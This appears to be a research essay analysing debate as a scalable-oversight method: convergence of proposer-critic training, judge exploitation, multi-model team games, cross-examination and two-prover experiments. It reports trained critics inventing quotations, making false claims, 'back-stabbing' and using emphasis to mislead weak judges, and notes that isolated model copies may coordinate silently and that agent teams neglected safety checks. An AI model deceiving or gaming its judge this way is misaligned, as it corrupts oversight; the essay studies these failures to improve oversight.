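If a cycle takes 20% of the run, an opponent from 5% later is a quarter of a cycle ahead and the win rate is 41%, which a careful test should detect. If a cycle takes the whole run, the win rate is 47%, a difference that noise could easily hide. If a cycle takes 10% of the run, the opponent is half a cycle ahead and the average win rate is exactly 50%. The test therefore provides good evidence against large cycles of medium length, but weaker evidence against slow or small ones.

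The narrow window also can't show whether critics forget how to expose lies, which Irving and colleagues feared they might. To check for this, one would pair late critics with much earlier proposers, and late proposers with much earlier critics. Arnesen's tournament compared all the checkpoints from its last round, but those models had trained on recorded debates.

### How the critic took over

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long answers. They also report, in their summary of the work, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think the critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

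A simple calculation shows why accuracy can collapse when the critic always wins. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposer's answer is correct. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The proposer's expected reward is

$$pa + (1-p)b,$$

which rises with $p$ at the rate $a-b$. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, and the proposer gains nothing by being correct.

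Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. All the debate runs with these limits had similar peak accuracy, although the critic sometimes dominated at 150 words, when it used bold text and emphatic language. The critic also found real gaps in solutions. In one debate, the proposer tried to minimize an expression and chose a value at which a cubic equation would have needed three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root there, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. At other times the critic quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

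The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. It often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply to the critique raised accuracy nearly to the level that the standard judge reached without this extra turn, but the proposer's replies included accusations and text in capital letters.

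Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A word limit is one such restriction, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Accuracy doesn't always fall when the critic exploits the judge. In another 2026 experiment, Qwen3-30B played both debaters on competition mathematics, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the proposer became more accurate even as the critic misled the judge with spurious critiques.

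In the version with two critiques, the judge was much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic had learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and condemn it harshly in its final one, which the researchers called a "back-stab". The same trend appeared more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

This combination makes sense because the proposer's incentive depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. If a lenient judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, the proposer gains 0.1 in expected reward by being correct instead of wrong. If a critic makes the judge so harsh that it accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, that gain rises to 0.25. When 90% of the proposer's answers are correct, the lenient judge is right 83% of the time and the harsh one 37% of the time.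 The harsh judge still gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be accurate.

The improvement is weak evidence for debate. The published curves come from a single random seed, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had already nearly mastered the problems. They think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

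The critic's behaviour is easier to interpret. It spoke last, received more reward for every rejection, and was not penalised for false claims. Nothing in these rules would make a well-trained critic stop misleading a judge that believed it. The data don't show that the strategies had settled, but the strategies were moving towards exploiting the judge, and better convergence wouldn't have prevented that.

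Critics that haven't trained against the judge can do less damage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained critics on programming and logic problems with five pairs of debater and judge models. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct answers it rejected. In the formula, $b$ fell and $a$ stayed about the same. Adding a critic didn't help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge often repeated the critic's claims without checking them.

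Training changes the critic's incentive because the critic can also win by lowering $a$. A panel of judges might help prevent this, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no significant improvement in group accuracy from any of the panels of language models it tested. The debaters in that study weren't trained against the panels, so the result doesn't show whether a panel would be harder to exploit than a single judge.

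Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as its attacks improve that answer. But discarding the critic's text doesn't remove whatever the shared weights have learned about misleading a judge. They leave the effect of debate training on deception in general to future work.

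### Whether the critic has to keep learning

If the critic is frozen, the proposer faces a fixed reward that depends on the critic and judge together. The proposer and critic can't cycle because the critic never changes, but the proposer can learn to exploit both the critic and the judge. Training the critic makes convergence harder, but it stops the proposer from relying on one critic's blind spots.

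The evidence on whether training the critic is worthwhile is mixed. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, so they consider it essential to train both sides. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) also found that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones on factual writing and code. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found no measurable benefit from optimizing the critic.

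Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. Choosing the solution with the best score out of $n$ random draws then stands in for training, with a larger $n$ representing more training. If a solution ranks $r$-th from the bottom among 50, this procedure picks it with probability

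$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n.$$

For the top solution, this is 2% when $n = 1$ and 18% when $n = 10$. The critic similarly picks whichever of its critiques lowers the proposer's score the most.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Choosing the best of ten critiques did not significantly change accuracy further. Letting the proposer answer the critique helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

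The main comparisons used only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says they can't settle whether optimizing the critic is useful. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples may be too weak an optimization to find a fixed critic's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can also find a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, while best-of-n sampling selects separately for each question. That could explain why Kenton and colleagues got worse results with frozen critics.

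The method also avoids the problem of convergence by working out the critic's choice for every solution first and the proposer's choice afterwards, so the two players never repeatedly adjust to each other. It can help a developer choose promising rules for a debate, but not predict whether training under those rules will converge.

Another 2026 study similarly avoided learning by computing the agents' best moves in a new version of the image game from Irving and colleagues' original paper. One agent names the class of an image, such as a digit, and the judge sees only 4 of the image's 36 squares. The agent either chooses all four or shares the choice with an opponent who wants the judge to doubt the claim. To vary the agents' strength, the researchers used quantilizers, which pick at random from an agent's best few moves instead of always taking the best one.

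With a frozen judge and no opponent, agents' accuracy at naming the correct class fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between fully random and perfect play, across six sets of images. Failure to converge can't explain the drop, because the researchers calculated the best play exactly. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level, but it never exceeded the accuracy of fully random play by more than 2.9 points. The opponent mostly kept the agent from exploiting the judge and added little useful information. When the researchers trained the judge on the games it had to decide, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over a single agent.

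### A prover-estimator run that barely learned

In prover-estimator debate, a prover divides a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters on questions about long texts. They report that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, and conclude that gradient learning doesn't reliably find the behavior that is incentivized at equilibrium.

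Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the players barely changed during training and so could neither cycle nor learn to exploit anyone. They mainly used Llama models with 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 100 iterations, and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, for at most 20 updates. The prover's KL divergence from its original version stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without a clear trend.

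Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, also did not clearly improve. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. Because the subclaims made so little sense, the prover could hardly learn which ones to choose.

Guan and Hou's game also differed from the one in the theory. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's, and the prover has to say whether a probability is too high or too low. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to match labels from a commercial language model, and they do not describe requiring the prover to say in which direction a probability is wrong. They did update the estimator more often than the prover, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.

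The paper also shows signs of carelessness. Its abstract describes an analysis of the models' internal representations that the paper doesn't include. The methods section describes two trained baselines, but the results compare the debaters only with an untrained version. The bibliography credits *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* to Michael, Shlegeris and Perez, while Kenton and colleagues list Michael and six different co-authors. These problems don't invalidate the training curves, but the experiment is weak evidence about prover-estimator debate. It does show that small models may not produce arguments coherent enough for the incentives to matter.

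### Training a fresh opponent

None of these experiments trains a new opponent against the final policy. To do this for the Google DeepMind runs, a developer would have to train a new critic against the frozen proposer, with the same judge and word limit, and a new proposer against the frozen critic.

Suppose the proposer earns 0.70 against its original critic. A newly trained critic lowers this to 0.45, while a newly trained proposer earns 0.75 against the original critic. The critic's side could therefore gain at least 0.25 and the proposer's side at least 0.05, so the run is at least 0.30 from equilibrium, measured as the sum of the possible gains.

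The same test can distinguish a failure to converge from convergence to exploiting the judge. If a well-trained new critic earns much more reward than the old one, the old critic wasn't giving its best reply and the run hadn't converged. If neither new player earns much more, but the judge still rejects many correct answers or accepts many wrong ones, the debaters have probably settled on exploiting the judge. To tell the difference, the developer would need both the rewards and problems with known answers.

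Kenton and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment for a different purpose. The critic's reward had levelled off early in their main runs, and they wanted to know whether it could do better. They froze an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash as the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to recognize correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

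This experiment weakens the argument that a flat reward shows training has converged. If a critic can tell which solutions are wrong but learns only slowly to convince the judge, a flat reward may mean that learning has become difficult, not that no better strategy exists. The experiment doesn't measure exploitability, because the proposer hadn't been through debate training and the critic received no reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct answer.

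A fresh critic could get stuck in the same way, or have too little training to catch up, like the exploiters in the attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league. A developer would need to train the new critic at least as much as the original, preferably from several starting points, before treating its failure to win as evidence of an equilibrium.

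## Debates with several models on each side

Adding a second model to a debating side doesn't always create a team in the game-theoretic sense. Whether it does depends on how the judge scores the speeches and what each model can see when it writes. For the same reason, a debate between two single models can be a game between teams.

### Which game each design creates

A debate with one debater per side, each remembering everything it has read and thought, is an ordinary two-player game if each debater chooses a complete strategy, meaning a rule for what to write in every situation. The minimax theorem then applies. But training adjusts network weights, and payoffs aren't linear in the weights, so gradient steps can stop at a point where no small change helps, although a larger one would.

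Several proposers facing one critic form an adversarial team game if they share a reward that depends on how their texts combine. For example, one might state a lemma and another might write the proof that uses it. If the proposers instead write separate answers, and the judge scores each one against the critic and adds up the scores, the team problem disappears. This also works with several models on both sides. Suppose the payoff is a sum of contests between one model from each side,

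$$f(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} x_i^\top A_{ij}\, y_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the payoff table for model $i$ against model $j$. No term multiplies the choices of two teammates, so $f$ is linear in each side's strategies taken together and the minimax theorem holds. The hard case, which Anagnostides and colleagues proved PPAD-complete for two against two, requires a verdict that depends on how teammates' speeches fit together.

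A single debater becomes a team if it loses its earlier reasoning between turns. This can't happen in the simplest debates of Kenton and colleagues, where each role speaks only once, but their longer version gives the proposer a rebuttal. If a developer discarded the proposer's private reasoning before the rebuttal, the proposer would become a team of two facing one critic. Passing the model's private notes on to its later turns would restore its memory. The training method of Kenton and colleagues also treats the turns somewhat separately. It picks one turn at random and compares alternative texts for it while keeping the earlier turns fixed, so it never directly compares complete plans for opening and rebuttal.

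Kenton and colleagues also use one set of weights for both roles. This resembles the symmetric learning in the 2025 theorem by Anagnostides and colleagues. Proposer and critic have different jobs, so a single debate isn't the symmetric contest that the theorem requires, but it becomes one if every model plays each role half the time. Let $r(p,c)$ be the proposer's reward when it uses strategy $p$ against critic $c$. A model that proposes with $p$ and criticizes with $c$ then earns, against a model that uses $p'$ and $c'$,

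$$\tfrac12\left[r(p,c') - r(p',c)\right],$$

and swapping the models reverses the sign.

When both roles share one set of weights, random noise can't make the two sides drift apart, so it doesn't stop the theorem from applying. But the theorem shows only that some symmetric contests are hard. If the payoffs of the contest above fit in a table and the model can choose $p$ and $c$ separately, the contest is easy because it is then an ordinary two-player game. The theorem doesn't settle whether sharing weights makes it hard.

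When the proposer and critic share weights, each update adds their gradients, so training can stop when the gradients cancel. If raising a weight would help the proposer at a rate of 0.3 and hurt the critic at the same rate, the weight stays where it is, even though each role would gain if it could change the weight for itself alone. This matters less in a large network, where some weights may affect the model's behaviour under only one of the two prompts.

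| Design | Game | Most relevant result | Assumption not met or not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debater per side, full memory | Two-player zero-sum | Minimax theorem | Payoffs are linear in whatever training adjusts |
| Several models per side, speeches scored separately | Equivalent to two-player zero-sum | Minimax theorem | The same, and the judge ignores how teammates' speeches fit together |
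| Several proposers with a joint verdict, one critic | Adversarial team game | Polynomial-time algorithms find a Nash equilibrium | The critic finds its best reply before every update |
| Several models on both sides, joint verdicts | Two-team zero-sum | Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete | Real debates resemble the worst cases |
| One debater per side, reasoning discarded between turns | Team game in which each turn is a player | Depends on whether one side forgets or both do | Later turns need information that the transcript lacks |
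| One set of weights in both roles | Symmetric contest, if averaged over roles | No efficient symmetric rule works in every such contest, unless PPAD is easy | Real debates resemble the hard contests |

### A penalty for contradictions

A judge would reasonably trust a side less if its members contradicted each other. The following constructed example illustrates how this could destabilize training, but no experiment has shown that real debates behave this way.

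*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. This argument fails at a different step depending on what "the iceberg" means. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase.

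Suppose each side has two models that write at the same time without seeing each other's texts. Each model on side A uses one of the two meanings, and each model on side B attacks one of the two steps. If both sides are consistent, A loses when the attack hits the faulty step and wins when it misses. If only one side contradicts itself, it wins with probability $(1-\omega)/2$. If both do, each side wins half the time. Doubling A's probability of winning and subtracting one gives exactly the payoffs of generalized matching pennies, the game in which Kalogiannis and colleagues showed that standard gradient methods fail.

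At $\omega = 0$, the score is the average of four separate contests, one for each pairing of a speech by A with a speech by B. The sides then circle the equilibria as in ordinary matching pennies. Any $\omega$ above zero makes plain gradient learning spiral outward. At $\omega = 0.2$, a side that contradicts itself still wins 40% of the time against a consistent one, but each full turn around the equilibrium multiplies the sides' distance from it by about 3.5. If a contradiction lowers a side's win rate by more than about seven percentage points, the extragradient method doesn't converge near the equilibrium at any step size.

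The equilibrium would also be of little use to a judge. All four models choose at random, so each side contradicts itself in half of all debates, and both sides are consistent in only a quarter.

Barnes and Christiano noticed a similar problem. They imagine two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, in which teammates must make the same move or lose, all four players are copies of one another, and neither team can coordinate in secret. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which everybody picks each move a third of the time, since nobody gains by switching alone. But if one team switched to always playing rock, it would win seven rounds in nine and lose one. Without shared randomness, no pair of strategies is safe from such joint switches, because teammates who randomize independently sometimes fail to match, and a team that always makes the same move is predictable. Barnes and Christiano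 think the game has no equilibrium, which is reasonable if "equilibrium" means that a whole team can't gain by switching together, since copies of one model are likely to change together.

A developer could let the second model on each side read its teammate's speech before writing its own. The first speech then serves as a shared coin flip, provided the opponents must commit before seeing it. Scoring the speeches separately would also remove the push away from equilibrium, but the judge would lose a good way of catching lies.

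Teammates in the example also have no natural way to choose the same option, because both options are equally good. Honest teams in a debate could find it easier to coordinate, since two models that both report what they believe will usually agree without any arrangement, while two liars have to settle on the same lie. Whether this is enough to stabilize training would depend on how often honest models disagree and how severely the judge punishes them for it.

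### Questioning a copy that can't confer

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to expose debaters who keep changing what they mean. A debater may question a copy of its opponent that has seen the debate only up to the point where the opponent made a certain claim. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The honest debater then attacks the conclusion that water spills if the copy answers no, or the claim that the displacement increases if it answers yes.

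A dishonest debater might answer at random to avoid committing itself, but the honest debater can question several copies of it that don't know about one another. If each copy picks one of the two meanings with equal probability, five copies will all agree one time in 16. Otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge two conflicting answers. This stops working if the copies learn what the others said, or how the debate went after the claim, because they can then adapt their answers. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a debater might still get away with being evasive.

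In theory, cross-examination expands the set of questions a debate can settle. Irving and colleagues showed that optimal debate can settle any question in PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time, so a solution can be exponentially long.

Suppose a debater lies about the result of a computation that takes exponentially many steps, and each intermediate state is too large to write down. The debater can describe the halfway state vaguely, then reinterpret the description to defend whichever half is under attack. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask isolated copies of the debater about single bits of any state. If a copy bases its answers on one definite state, they show which half contains an error. The debate continues with that half until only one step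 remains, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. This argument assumes that the honest debater can predict the copy's answers because both debaters are copies of one model. Two different models might not be able to predict each other's answers well enough.

Computer scientists use the same principle in multi-prover interactive proofs, where a verifier with limited computing power questions two powerful provers separately. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, list what various protocols can decide if all players play optimally. A protocol with a single prover that answers over many rounds can decide the problems in PSPACE, as can one with two debaters. A protocol with two isolated provers that share a goal can decide the problems in NEXP.

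The provers may agree on a joint strategy and share random numbers before the questioning starts, but they may not communicate during it. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that their two-prover systems are valid exactly when the players are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the provers may share randomness. Letting teammates share a hidden random draw before the debate therefore doesn't weaken the verifier's guarantee, and it also gives a game between two teams a single value. The harm comes from coordination after the questions arrive, so a developer could allow the draw but would have to prevent teammates from communicating during questioning.

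Isolating the models in software may not prevent them from coordinating, since models with similar training can do so without exchanging messages. Protocols with several models need a definition of independence, and UK AISI lists finding the right one as an open problem.

Similar errors also weaken agreement as evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, study cooperative debates in which $N$ models answer a question and the majority wins. If $\rho$ is the highest correlation between two models' choices of any given answer, their bound on the error treats the group as if it contained only

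$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models count as about 1.7, and no number of models counts as more than two. Liu and colleagues expect the correlation to increase over a debate, because everybody reads increasingly similar texts. A judge that rewards a side for agreeing with itself would therefore often be rewarding shared habits.

### Experiments with two provers

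Hammond and Adam-Day trained provers and verifiers on two tasks. In one, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. A verifier with a single prover learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly. Adding a second prover didn't improve accuracy, whether the two provers cooperated or debated. They attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other, but this is harder to learn with two provers. A protocol that is more powerful in theory can therefore be harder to learn.

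The other task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o played the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o mini played the verifier. The researchers inserted subtle bugs into half the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. They fine-tuned the models in eight rounds, each time on earlier conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly.

Training with either one prover or two isolated provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, the largest gains of any protocol. The second prover helped in the hardest cases, the programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten runs of the trained models. The share of these programs was lowest with two provers. However, this ranking depended on how the researchers trained the models. When they replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the correct answers during training, and did so gradually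 less often, every protocol had fewer such failures and debate did particularly well.

These experiments don't test convergence in a two-team zero-sum game, because the verifier is a single player whose interests are only partly opposed to the provers'. The provers' goal is for the verifier to accept every program, while the verifier's goal is to accept only the correct ones, so their goals agree whenever the program is correct. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a method that lets the prover learn much faster than the verifier and converges locally to an equilibrium led by the verifier, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

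### Two models trained against each other

Most debate training uses one model in both roles. Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, trained two models to compete at mathematics. One drafts a solution, and the other reads a summary of it, without the final answer, before solving the same problem. They swap roles at every step. If $c_a$ and $c_b$ are 1 when the drafter and the challenger are correct and 0 otherwise, the challenger earns

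$$2c_b + c_b(1 - c_a),$$

plus a small reward for correct formatting. It therefore gets 3 for a correct answer when the drafter failed and 2 when the drafter succeeded.

With the smallest base model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the trained pair solved 61% of 300 held-out problems, compared with 46% for a pair trained without the bonus for beating the drafter and 30% for a single model trained in the standard way. The pair writes two solutions for every problem, but a standard model that also wrote two, by revising its own first attempt, solved only 35%. When Beliaev kept the roles fixed during training, the pair solved 52%.

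These results provide little evidence about convergence in debate. An answer key determines correctness, so there is no judge to mislead. The game isn't zero-sum either, because the drafter's reward depends only on its own answer and doesn't fall when the challenger beats it. The two models therefore can't cycle through responses to each other as players can in matching pennies. Beliaev also stopped training at a fixed budget, while the pair was still improving.

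A version that more closely resembled a zero-sum game had little effect. Beliaev added the challenger's margin over the drafter, $c_b - c_a$, to its reward for being correct. This pair solved 49% of problems, compared with 46% without competition, and the difference could easily be noise. The drafter's result is already fixed when the challenger writes, so subtracting it doesn't change which answers get the highest reward. Beliaev concedes that the successful bonus may work simply by giving more weight to difficult problems, in which case competition isn't the cause.

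The two models also shared the same frozen base model. Each added a small set of weights to it, and the two sets differed at the start only by a little random noise. Beliaev didn't measure whether the models developed different blind spots. Each result comes from a single training run, and each pair's score is for the order of the two models that worked better on the test problems.

### Who checks the whole argument

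Models on the same side of a debate need to notice when their combined argument is false, even if each part looks fine. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in teams that had no opponents. A single agent, or a manager with eight programmers, wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

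With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves when working alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in a team on another task.

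Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4 after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This drop may overstate the behaviours' importance, because the language model that labelled the transcripts knew each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours explained the gap less clearly.

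Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of detected cases by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

The experiments didn't train the agents as teams, so they can't show what learning from a shared reward would do. A debating side could use a similar arrangement, with one model responsible for the truth of the complete argument and able to edit every speech. That would make the side more like a single player and leave fewer changes that several models have to make together. But the editing model must not advise copies under cross-examination, because their answers are useful only if nobody can adjust them to fit the rest of the argument.
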